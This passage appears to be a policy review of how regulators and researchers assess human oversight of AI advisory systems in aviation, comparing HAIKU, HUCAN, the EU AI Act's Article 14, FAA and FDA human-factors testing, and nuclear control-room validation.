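| Competencies and training | 18 | Changes to licences, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise |
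| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, pay, legal liability and well-being |

Each requirement is a question that the review team answers with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, along with a written justification. Two of the questions on errors and failures concern training: "Is the human trained on AI error modes and how to verify AI results?" and "Has the human seen examples of AI incorrect information/advice in simulation training?" Another is whether there are "sufficient 'unfiltered' (non-AI) displays of critical functions" for the human to verify the system's status independently.

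These questions address over-reliance more directly than EASA's objectives, which mostly concern the operator's own inputs. The question about unfiltered displays would expose the flaw in the diversion adviser that fills in the runway condition itself. Showing trainees some wrong advice should also help them expect it. But none of the three questions sets a standard of performance, so a single wrong recommendation in one training session would be enough to answer yes to the question about training.

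Kirwan adapts the requirements to a project's progress using NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a system in operation. At levels 1 and 2, a team mainly decides who will be in charge and whether people will use speech, touch or a keyboard. At levels 3 and 4, it builds early prototypes and works on how people will understand what the AI is doing. At levels 5 and 6, operators try a full version in a realistic simulation, and risk studies cover the errors they make and others that could occur. Training, staffing and acceptance follow at levels 7 to 9. Kirwan also recommends monitoring the system in service, particularly for the first 6 to 12 months.

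Kirwan considers levels 3 to 6 the critical ones because they determine how people and the AI will interact. Letting teams defer questions keeps the early reviews manageable, but the deferred questions are mostly about training and organisation, the areas where the HAIKU set adds most to EASA's. Kirwan still advises considering staffing early, since it can be a "deal-breaker" for a project.

### Applying the requirements to prototypes

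*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a review works, using an earlier set of 160 questions. A human-factors specialist leads a team that includes the design owner, an AI developer and at least one operator who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. The team goes through the questions, draws a diagram of what the human and the AI do at each moment, and looks for ways the joint work could fail. Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus preparation.

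Their example is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which proposes an order for landings and take-offs on a single runway and displays it to the tower controller. The analysis found problems in procedures as well as equipment. If the link between the AI and the display fails, the controller keeps seeing an outdated sequence. Aircraft from a flying school may appear on radar without warning, and the controller must then add them to the sequence by hand. A controller who takes over while the sequence is changing has to understand the new order immediately, so the team recommended adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist.

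HAIKU also has a diversion assistant, COMBI, which closely resembles the hypothetical adviser. When both the destination and the planned alternate become unavailable, a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. COMBI suggests up to three in less than a minute, and the crew can query its suggestions. The time saved could be valuable when fuel is short. But the crew also reads the weather and runway reports during those 12 to 15 minutes, and with a faster answer they may skip the reading that would have shown them the answer was wrong.

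Kirwan gives the most detail on FOCUS, a cockpit assistant for a pilot flying alone. A lightning strike or similar shock can impair a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects this startle response from signals such as breathing and heart rate, compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. Five pilots tried it in an A320 simulator, and in December 2023 the design team spent a day going through the requirements. The team identified 27 issues for design changes or further tests, including how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether it interferes with other alerts, and how the pilot can keep an overall view of the emergency. The team also added spoken directions and tested the changes in a second simulation with 12 pilots.

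The design teams found the reviews useful and sometimes provocative, and 27 issues is a good result for one day's work. But Kirwan did not compare the reviews with an ordinary human-factors assessment, so it is unclear how many of the issues reviewers would have found with a shorter list.

A more serious objection to a long checklist is that a team can satisfy it without showing that people perform well. HAIKU's own answers illustrate the problem. One item is whether the human trusts the AI without over-trusting it and has been taught to recognise its malfunctions. Kirwan records a yes for the three prototypes, but according to the justification, the participants had no such teaching and did not over-trust the assistants because they knew these were prototypes. Users of a product that an authority has approved will not have that reason for caution.

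In another example, Kirwan and colleagues answered yes to whether controllers using ISA can tell when a situation is resolved, but noted that some participants had missed the arrows that mark a change of sequence. According to Kirwan's 2025 description, ISA makes its proposed change if the controller does nothing for a short time. A controller who missed the arrows could therefore accept a new landing order without knowing it.

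The teams also answered yes when asked whether people can detect the AI's errors. Pilots in the simulations noticed when something was wrong, usually because of a mistake in the assistant's database. But the simulations had not yet produced any edge cases, the unusual situations in which learned systems are most likely to fail. And unless experimenters plant errors and count how many the pilots miss, undetected errors will not appear in the record. The reviews also typically lasted only one day, so in eight hours the teams had less than three minutes for each of the 165 questions, although they could skip those that did not apply.

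Kirwan partly answers this in the January 2025 preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, which gives three reasons for using questions. The set is meant primarily for designers and product teams, not for regulators as a certification tool. Nobody is yet sure how best to do many of these things. And questions may encourage more creative answers than statements would.

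This is convincing for a design review. An honest "to be decided" is more useful at that stage than a pass, and the reviews did lead to changes. But an authority could not adopt the set as it stands, because someone would first have to decide what level of performance counts as a yes and then measure it in the kind of simulation that HAIKU already runs.

### HUCAN: bringing certification into air traffic research

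The SESAR project HUCAN has worked on connecting design with approval. Research teams often approach the regulator only after much of a technology has been developed, when a conflict with the rules can force an expensive redesign. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues propose that teams consider the regulator's objectives in every round of design. A team starts by determining the system's level of automation and maturity, the certification objectives that apply, and which of ten performance areas matter. These areas include safety, human factors, liability and environmental sustainability.

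HUCAN measures maturity using both Technology Readiness Levels and Human Readiness Levels. The second scale describes how ready a technology is for the people who will use it, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a US professional body, published it as a standard in 2021. Using both scales makes it harder to overlook that no controller has used nearly finished software during a busy hour.

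The assessment itself has seven steps. For the tool that recommends a turn but overlooks a third aircraft, they might look like this:

1. Set the scope and the criteria. The team might require controllers to reject nearly every turn that would create a new conflict.
2. Describe the whole operation, including people's tasks and the assumptions behind the design.
3. List the conditions that can vary, from ordinary delays in data and reaction times to rare failures and extreme weather.
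4. Construct critical scenarios. In one, the third aircraft enters the airspace just as one controller hands over to another.
5. Assess the scenarios, for example in a simulation with working controllers.
6. Compare the results with the criteria, then either change the design or move on to the next level of maturity.
7. If the results are too uncertain, collect more data or improve the method, and repeat step 5.

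HUCAN also provides a toolbox of 15 methods for these steps. It includes failure mode and effects analysis for safety but not for human factors, in line with the project's earlier criticism.

Lanzi and colleagues say this approach goes "beyond ticking the box of attaining specific objectives", because a team weighs several performance areas together and feeds the results back into the design. The first step answers the checklist objection better, because it requires a criterion that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance. HAIKU's questions include no such criterion. However, the team agrees the criteria with its stakeholders, so the value of this step depends largely on how strict a standard they choose.

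A group of experts from regulators (including EASA), industry and research reviewed the method and considered it sound and useful. But the developers and the organisations that would deploy such systems found the process difficult to apply, asked for operational guidelines and wanted the toolbox to fit existing industrial practice better. Lanzi and colleagues acknowledge that teams still need to try the framework on multiple use cases. So far, only its logic and expert opinion support it, and there is no evidence that it improves controllers' performance.

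The project also compared EASA's concept paper with the SESAR Project Handbook, which research teams follow, and found gaps in both. The handbook is more mature on human factors, with structured guidance and practical tools for each stage of development, while EASA lacks standard assessment methods and performance indicators specific to AI. The handbook has no apparent counterpart to EASA's learning assurance. On safety, EASA offers guidance specific to AI but leaves developers to define the metrics for each application, whereas SESAR has predefined indicators. Both need ethical guidance that is more specific to aviation.

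To close the human-factors gap, Lanzi and colleagues suggest adding measures of human-AI teaming, trust and explanation quality to SESAR's assessments. Teams could then use the results to show how far they meet EASA's objectives. Lanzi and colleagues do not do the harder work of specifying these measures. They also left certification specifications such as CS-25 out of their comparison, so their finding about missing methods applies to the concept paper, not to everything EASA accepts. The lack of agreed measures is more serious in air traffic control, because applicants for cockpit systems at least have GAMA's method.

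### The United States: guidance for buyers and missing evidence

The FAA buys air traffic systems, so it can influence a design long before approval. Smith, Roth, Sarter and colleagues wrote their 2025 guidance for human-factors specialists and AI developers, and for the systems engineers and programme managers who take part in research and purchasing. This is close to what Kirwan wants from early design. A programme manager can write a trial with controllers into a contract at little cost, but adding one after delivery may mean renegotiating.

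For aircraft, the FAA is more cautious about adding requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency will consider new approaches only when existing methods are clearly insufficient. In one early project, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. Its opening submission to the FAA described the network and its intended use, the training data and process, and test results for the trained model. The paper mentions no evidence on how pilots used the recommendations. That omission is defensible for a low-risk function in which a network replaces a conventional algorithm and the pilot still decides, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that changes what the pilot does.

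Anyone who wants wider requirements for US aircraft therefore has to show where existing methods fall short. Neogi and colleagues argue this in detail for safety assessment. For each failure, analysts have to predict how it will affect the crew and how the crew will respond. They can often base these predictions on long experience with familiar aircraft, but that experience no longer applies when a design gives people and machines new roles. The predictions then need new evidence from studies with pilots.

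After the 737 MAX accidents, airworthiness authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE to address human responses in safety assessment. Manufacturers examine crew reactions, but each follows its own internal process. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate predictions of crew reactions or what justification is enough. An SAE subcommittee has begun drafting reports on the subject.

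Researchers have studied how pilots fail much more than how they succeed. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Pilots evidently do something valuable in such situations, but designers have little data on what it is or which routine tasks maintain that ability. Automating one of those tasks could make pilots less able to cope with a surprise, and the loss would not be apparent in normal operation.

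Kirwan identifies further gaps. Engineers know general ways in which AI fails, such as biased data and unusual inputs, but cannot yet predict when a particular kind of system will fail in a particular operation. Researchers cannot predict from a system's design when its users will become complacent. Kirwan suggests running simulations for months instead of days or weeks, to give habits time to form. Researchers also do not know whether treating an AI system as a member of the team improves performance.

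Neogi and colleagues conclude that standards for new forms of human-machine teaming cannot come before the fundamental research. This poses a problem for a set of 165 requirements, and Kirwan partly concedes the point by calling the set provisional and describing teamworking as perhaps the area that most urgently needs research. The two positions are compatible if authorities distinguish between kinds of requirement. Authorities can already require an applicant to test whether crews notice bad advice, since the test does not depend on knowing the best design. A detailed rule on how to divide tasks between a pilot and an AI system would have much less research to support it.

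Waiting for complete knowledge is not realistic, so Neogi and colleagues propose introducing new forms of teaming first in operations where the public benefit justifies an unknown risk, such as fighting wildfires or hurricane relief. Data collected there could reveal problems before they cause losses. These operations would provide experience with real crews, but that experience would not transfer automatically to airlines, because a firefighting pilot has constant reasons to look outside, while an airline crew may spend months with a system that has never been wrong.

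## Keeping decisions with the human: pilots' associations and the EU AI Act

A design team that uses Kirwan's questions has to decide whether the human or the AI is in charge. Pilots' associations don't want to leave that choice to the team. They think a qualified person must always make the decisions, and that regulators should approve only equipment that lets the person do so in practice.

Their case is strongest in situations nobody foresaw. Developers can test a diversion adviser only in conditions they thought of, and crews will eventually meet others. In the incidents Neogi and colleagues cite, crews often had no checklist for the malfunction and still prevented a catastrophe. If software makes the decision, crews cannot provide that protection in the situations where the training data help least. Somebody also has to answer for the outcome, and it is hard to justify holding pilots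 responsible for a choice they could not control.

### The pilots' joint paper

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out this position most fully in their joint paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, published on 12 December 2025.

The pilots' associations want an AI system to present options to the pilot, "never a fixed outcome", and to show how it selected them and its level of confidence in them. The pilot then chooses an option, or none, and starts any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The diversion adviser roughly fits this description, but HAIKU's landing-sequence tool does not, because it changes the order of aircraft if the controller does nothing.

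ECA and IFALPA also want regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about options. The collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners gives the crew one instruction, to climb or descend, and no alternative. Pilots accept that because engineers specified the logic, crews train on it and there are only seconds to act. These are good reasons, and they concern predictability and time rather than the number of options. Showing three unsuitable airports is no safer than showing one, and a crew short of fuel may simply take the first.

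The demand for the same standards is stronger as an argument against leniency. ECA and IFALPA object to any suggestion that regulators should scrutinise a system less, or accept understanding it less, because it is labelled "AI". They say that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance.

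How much this demand would exclude depends on what counts as tracing. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the system showed the operator at any given time, and a recorder can capture that as easily for a neural network as for a dial. Explaining why the network missed a small pale aircraft is much harder, because engineers can log every calculation and still not find a reason that a pilot would recognise. If tracing includes that explanation, the demand would rule out the camera display and most other machine-learning perception. EASA is more permissive, since it lets applicants who only partly meet its explainability objectives partly compensate with monitoring and backups.

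The two associations criticise regulators for trying to create trust. They call this "a branding exercise" that would make systems less safe, and they think trust should follow from certification, transparency and training. Their goal is calibrated trust, in which pilots rely on a system in proportion to its real capabilities and limits and challenge its output when necessary. That goal is sensible, but they propose no way to check whether a crew has reached it. They also say that a system used outside the conditions it was designed for may invent an answer without making this clear to the user, which would make calibration very difficult.

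Training should therefore go beyond operating instructions. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to practise thinking critically, making decisions under stress and using intuition, so that they keep these skills when automation is high. This would partly address Kirwan's concern about future pilots who have never worked without AI. Where AI helps to grade trainees, instructors and trainees must be able to interpret its assessments, and only trained pilots should decide how well a pilot has performed.

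Some of ECA's and IFALPA's demands on data could make human-factors evidence harder to collect. Eye tracking is the obvious way to learn whether a pilot looked out of the window, and HAIKU's FOCUS assistant depends on similar monitoring. The two associations accept such monitoring only if it is voluntary, protects pilots' privacy and is never used for surveillance or punishment. They also want collective consent and payment before anyone trains AI on pilots' operational data. An applicant who plans to measure over-reliance in service would be wise to reach an agreement with the crews first.

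The associations have pilots' expertise, but they also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and their paper presents no experiments. They claim that human intuition finds solutions an AI system can't. This is plausible for some emergencies, but they don't show how often pilots correct a system that is wrong.

In comments on NPA 2025-07 that Halldale quotes, ECA asks for more than an override. It wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA's proposal conflicts with this because it covers Level 2, where the system decides or acts under human oversight. The disagreement may not be urgent, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. However, the wording EASA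 adopts now could still be in force by then.

### Article 14, step by step

The EU's AI Act turns a similar idea into law for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as an airline, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

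The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the diversion adviser, the list would work out roughly like this:

- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. The crew would need to know that the training data included few winter diversions.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations.
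- Interpret the output correctly. First place in the ranking means that the network scored an airport highest, which is different from a finding that the aeroplane can stop there.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last ability is simple to provide in an advisory system, because the crew can switch it off. A Level 2 system that is steering an aeroplane cannot safely halt in mid-air, so its safe state would have to include a pilot who is ready to take over.

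Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, the article sets no required number of people, minimum time or detection rate.

The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it first appears. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias, but that the text does not directly require the bias to occur less often. They know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and they found little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers chose this one.

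### How the Act reaches aviation

Article 14 does not bind aircraft manufacturers directly, because civil aviation is one of the areas with its own approval system, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. EASA remains the authority that applicants deal with, and it wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the same requirements.

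The Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They became law through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which dates from 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July.

For aviation, the Omnibus's main change corrects the scope of Article 108, which originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus adds seven more articles of the aviation law, which deal with crew training, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. This brings in some of the training and organisational matters that Kirwan's requirements cover. EASA had left aerodromes to the last part of its rulemaking and may now have to address them sooner.

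"Taken into account" is still a loose obligation. The same regulation is stricter for machinery. The Commission must ensure that new machinery rules reflect the Act's requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation amendments contain no such deadline and do not mention Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Aviation's own rules on crew competence were not written for AI oversight.

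The Omnibus also clarifies that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. According to the regulation's recitals, systems intended solely to assist users do not meet the first test, and a manufacturer could describe the diversion adviser that way. Whether the adviser meets the second test would then depend on whether a wrong ranking from a working model counts as a malfunction, which is also unclear in GAMA's method. An authority could reasonably decide that it does. If it decided otherwise, Article 108 would not require anyone to consider Article 14 for the adviser.

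Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the high-risk requirements will not apply to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start date to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore have no official standard for what Article 14 requires on automation bias.

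### Responsibility without control

The captain who accepts the icy runway has all the authority that Article 14 describes. The captain could ignore the ranking, switch off the adviser or open the weather page, but accepts Airport A anyway. The airline can then say that a human made the final decision, and the manufacturer can point to a warning in the manual about automation bias. In this case, naming an overseer has made it easier to assign blame without preventing the accident.

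Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. People are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, and explanations of the AI's output do not guarantee that they will understand it or intervene reliably. An organisation can weaken oversight further by rewarding staff for accepting outputs quickly.

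Laux and Ruschemeier find a related mismatch in the AI Act. It explicitly requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers control many of the causes, such as workload, training and the social environment. They argue that Article 26 should be read to give deployers a similar duty. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

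Proving a violation would be difficult. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a pilot can misjudge a runway without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they decided. A captain who accepted every ranking within two seconds probably checked none of them. Experts may also disagree about the right decision, as in Laux and Ruschemeier's example of whether a hiring system treated women fairly. They are less likely to disagree about a runway, because they can compare its length with the distance the aeroplane needs to stop.

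A provider that worries about liability might also overdo the warnings and cause under-reliance, at the expense of the airline and its passengers.

Pilots' associations could accept most of this criticism. ECA and IFALPA themselves argue that people who remain accountable must have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. They also fear that shared authority would tempt crews to shift liability instead of choosing the best outcome. If oversight is often an illusion, one response is to rely on it less, but the pilots want regulators to test whether it is real.

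### Authority as something to test

The right to decide is of little use to people unless they have time to decide, information that can reveal an error, and a way to act. All three depend on the equipment and the operation, so an applicant can test for them before approval.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention and identify five preconditions. The tests in the table are examples for the diversion adviser.

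| Precondition | What the overseer needs | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant evidence, in time | Whether the ice report reaches the cockpit independently of the adviser |
| Information detection | To notice the evidence | How many crews open the report when the ranking is wrong |
| Information interpretation | To judge it correctly | How many of those crews conclude that the runway is too short |
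| Oversight capability | Authority, skill and willingness to act | How many then reject Airport A, including crews whose airline questions such refusals |
| Intervention feasibility | An action that still works | Whether enough fuel remains to reach another airport |

Time affects several of these and is the easiest to quantify. The overseer can prevent the harm only by noticing, judging and acting before the system's action takes effect. Suppose a landing-sequence tool applies its new order after 10 seconds unless the controller objects. A controller who needs 3 seconds to notice the change, 4 to judge it and 2 to reject it has one second to spare. If a radio call delays the noticing by 3 seconds, the total is 12, and the new order takes effect before the controller can reject it, despite having the formal authority to do so. An applicant should therefore test the tool with busy controllers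 as well as attentive ones.

Such conditions are useful because a design can fail them. For example, an authority cannot count the pilot as a safeguard when the camera display misses an aircraft inside a cloud. It has to require a better detector, a second sensor or limits on where the airline may rely on the display. This exposes the missing safeguard before approval, when the applicant can still change the design.

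Some errors are also invisible to any single overseer. If the adviser ranks an icy runway first on one winter flight in 200, most crews will never see the error, but an analyst who compares thousands of flights might notice it. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a slower layer of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. This fits the pilots' demand for continuous performance monitoring, provided pilots agree to share the data.

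The framework has had only limited testing, on paper. Gaube, Laux and colleagues applied a template based on it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This finding is useful, but they define effective oversight as making harm less likely and less severe, and they measured neither. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact.

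How an applicant tests the conditions matters as much as the list. The diversion adviser looks acceptable on paper, and only a trial in which crews are given a wrong ranking would reveal its weakness in the second row of the table. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias in this way, although they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies will impose the cost on every high-risk system. The cost should be easier to justify in aviation, where applicants already put crews in simulators to support certification.

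## Testing operator and system together: medical and nuclear practice

Medical-device makers already run trials much like the one Laux and Ruschemeier call a gold standard, and nuclear regulators expect something similar for control rooms. Specialists in both fields would make such trials the main basis for approving AI. They think regulators should judge a system by watching representative users do the critical tasks with the finished product, and give the result more weight than a checklist or the operator's formal authority.

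The best argument for testing operator and system together is that people predict their own behaviour badly. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. On a questionnaire, these pilots would have appeared safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that a participant in a medical device test may likewise make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints afterwards.

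Such a trial also does not require knowing why a neural network fails or which design is best. A regulator can check whether radiologists found the strokes that the software missed, and any design that gets them to do so can pass.

### The medical-device process

FDA sets out its method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It revised the document on 3 August 2026, but according to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the changes mainly affect definitions and paperwork. The recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a very similar process but uses different terms. For example, it calls the final test a "summative evaluation", while FDA calls it "human factors validation testing".

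For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the users, the settings and the interface. Nurses may program the pump in a dim ward while other alarms are sounding. The interface includes labels, instructions and training as well as the screen.
2. Find the use errors that could cause harm. The team studies problems with similar pumps, breaks the work into tasks, watches nurses and tries out prototypes with them.
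3. Define the critical tasks. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could seriously harm the patient or the user. Restarting the pump after changing a line is one.
4. Improve the design. FDA prefers to remove the hazard altogether. The next best option is a protective measure, such as an alarm when the pump has been paused too long, and the weakest is a warning or more training.
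5. Run the validation test, in which representative users do every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions.
6. Analyse each failure, and change and retest the design where necessary.

In the second step, FDA ranks errors by severity of harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. GAMA takes the same view of flight-crew errors. FDA adds that there are many errors that manufacturers cannot anticipate until they watch people use the device, so the process needs a test as well as an analysis.

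The test should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients at home will operate the pump, that means at least 30. The manufacturer's own employees normally cannot take part. IEC 62366-1 sets no minimum number of participants. It also lets the manufacturer select the most severe scenarios for the final test, whereas FDA expects the test to cover all critical tasks.

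Several of the FDA's rules keep the test close to real use. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, sometimes days, before the test, because people forget what they have learned. They are not allowed to think aloud, because users don't do that on a ward. Observers record errors, hesitation and "close calls", in which the user makes an error but recovers in time. The team interviews participants afterwards, but interviews cannot replace observation. The team also asks open questions to check knowledge that observers cannot see in use, such as whether a nurse understands a warning.

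The manufacturer must define success for each task in advance, but FDA sets no passing percentage. It asks what caused each failure and whether a better design would prevent it. One nurse who programs ten times the right dose may therefore matter more than five who open the wrong menu and go back. FDA does not accept extra training as a solution unless new data show that the training works, nor does it accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version. Serious errors may remain only if the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce them further and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

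FDA developed this process for equipment that does what its users tell it to, and its definition of use error shows why the process is difficult to apply to AI. The 2016 text defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result not caused solely by device failure. If software misses a stroke that a careful radiologist could have seen, and the radiologist misses it too, the radiologist's miss is a use error if the manufacturer expected radiologists to read every scan themselves. A manufacturer that leaves this expectation vague could describe the same event as a limitation of the software and leave it out of the human-factors test.

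### When the manufacturer need not submit a test

On 29 May 2026 FDA issued final guidance on how much of this evidence a manufacturer should submit, and began applying it on 1 August. FDA staff explained the three categories at a town hall meeting, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Category | Situation | What the manufacturer submits | FDA's example |
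|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with the same interface, users, uses, settings, training and labelling | A conclusion and a short summary | A better algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut |
| 2 | No critical tasks, none that the change affects, or good reasons why FDA does not need new test data | A written rationale | A new single-use blood lancet |
| 3 | Critical tasks, and a need for new test data | A full report with a validation test | An infusion pump whose programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a touchscreen |

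The choice between Categories 2 and 3 depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and whether existing safeguards are adequate. FDA added this step to the final version. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist at a law firm, expects manufacturers and FDA to disagree about it sometimes, and advises manufacturers to have test results ready even if they think they don't need to submit them. The categories determine only what manufacturers submit. FDA told the meeting that a Category 1 device is held to the same validation testing standard as a similar Category 3 device.

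The lesion example shows a weak point for AI. If a new algorithm finds 95 of every 100 lesions where the old one found 80, doctors who see it succeed nearly every time may search less carefully. The joint performance of doctor and software may then change even though the screen looks the same. In the sample text in Fiala and Maiorana's (2026) meeting slides, the manufacturer states that the interface, labelling, training, users and uses are unchanged and that no further safeguards are necessary, but it does not have to consider whether doctors will rely on the software differently.

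FDA's choice has practical advantages, because patients benefit when a better algorithm reaches hospitals quickly, and a test with 15 doctors might be too small to detect a modest loss of attention. These are reasons to use a different kind of test after a large improvement, but they do not show that the improvement leaves doctors' behaviour unchanged.

A new AI product could also avoid submitting a test. Software that flags strokes may show the radiologist only a coloured mark, and the manufacturer could argue for Category 2 on the grounds that this interface is simple and hospitals have used similar products for years. That argument is sensible for a lancet, but a simple mark from an AI system can be riskier than a complicated screen because it gives the radiologist little to check.

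### What FDA's guidance on AI adds

In its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, FDA says manufacturers should describe who will interpret the output, at what point in the clinical work, and how much more automated the work will be than under the current standard of care. If users can change a setting such as the threshold for an alert, the manufacturer should explain how that could affect decisions. FDA also counts as users the administrators who decide how a hospital deploys the device.

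The draft also covers what users need to know, including how the AI contributes to the device's purpose, what inputs it needs and how well it performs. FDA suggests putting this information in a short summary called a model card. It warns that visual explanations of an output could "significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed and validated them well. It also warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

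Some of the evidence FDA gives for transparency is less convincing. The agency cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, and says that suitable information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. More trust and more use are improvements only if users can still reject a wrong output.

Emergo by UL, another consultancy, expects the draft to shift validation tests towards how users interpret outputs, even when the device is physically simple to operate, and how the human and the AI perform as a team. For example, a manufacturer of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. This approach conflicts with leaving out test data because an interface is simple, and FDA could usefully resolve this conflict in the final version.

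*Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar* (Davis, Forton and Henry, 2026) recommends testing representative examples from each category of an AI system's output, as manufacturers already do with alarms, because the system can produce too many outputs to test them all. It also recommends checking whether later changes to the model call for more testing. This approach is practical, but it depends on the choice of categories. A team that sorts a stroke detector's outputs only into "flag" and "no flag" might test a few of each that all happen to be correct, so wrong outputs should be a separate category.

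The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency asked for views on generative AI in August and plans to draft advice on it in the same fiscal year.

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues tried to fill some of the gaps in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide that appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their university's summary, *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), reports their finding that current approval requirements only partly address these risks:

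- users misunderstand an output, partly because the system is opaque;
- they trust the system too much or too little;
- they show automation bias;
- they lose skills;
- the technology causes them stress;
- they start using the device for conditions outside its approved purpose;
- they make errors when the system changes or switches between operating modes.

A validation test can examine misunderstanding and automation bias fairly directly, but no day-long test will reveal loss of skill or use outside the approved purpose, which take time to develop. The guide's seven recommendations therefore cover the periods before and after launch. Before launch, manufacturers should define the users, the setting and the division of tasks, make results easy to understand, fit them into existing work, and provide training and a safe fallback. After launch, they should look for misuse and over-reliance,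 correct any problems they find and tell users about changes.

Mathias and colleagues based the guide on existing standards, published research and discussions with experts. They still plan to try this list of what to examine on actual devices, so there is no evidence yet that manufacturers who follow it produce safer devices.

### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review the human-factors work of nuclear plant applicants. One of the document's twelve elements, verification and validation, includes a large trial called integrated system validation. The applicant tests equipment, software and people together to find out whether the whole system supports safe operation of the plant.

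Crews of operators work in a simulator that reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the plant. The scenarios cover normal operation, accidents, heavy workload, and failures of instruments and displays. The applicant should also include situations likely to cause errors, to see whether crews recover. The applicant measures the state of the plant, such as whether the crew kept enough cooling water in the reactor, along with the crew's actions, workload and understanding of the situation. Before the trial, the applicant decides which measures are pass-or-fail and which only help to explain the results. If the design fails a pass-or-fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design.

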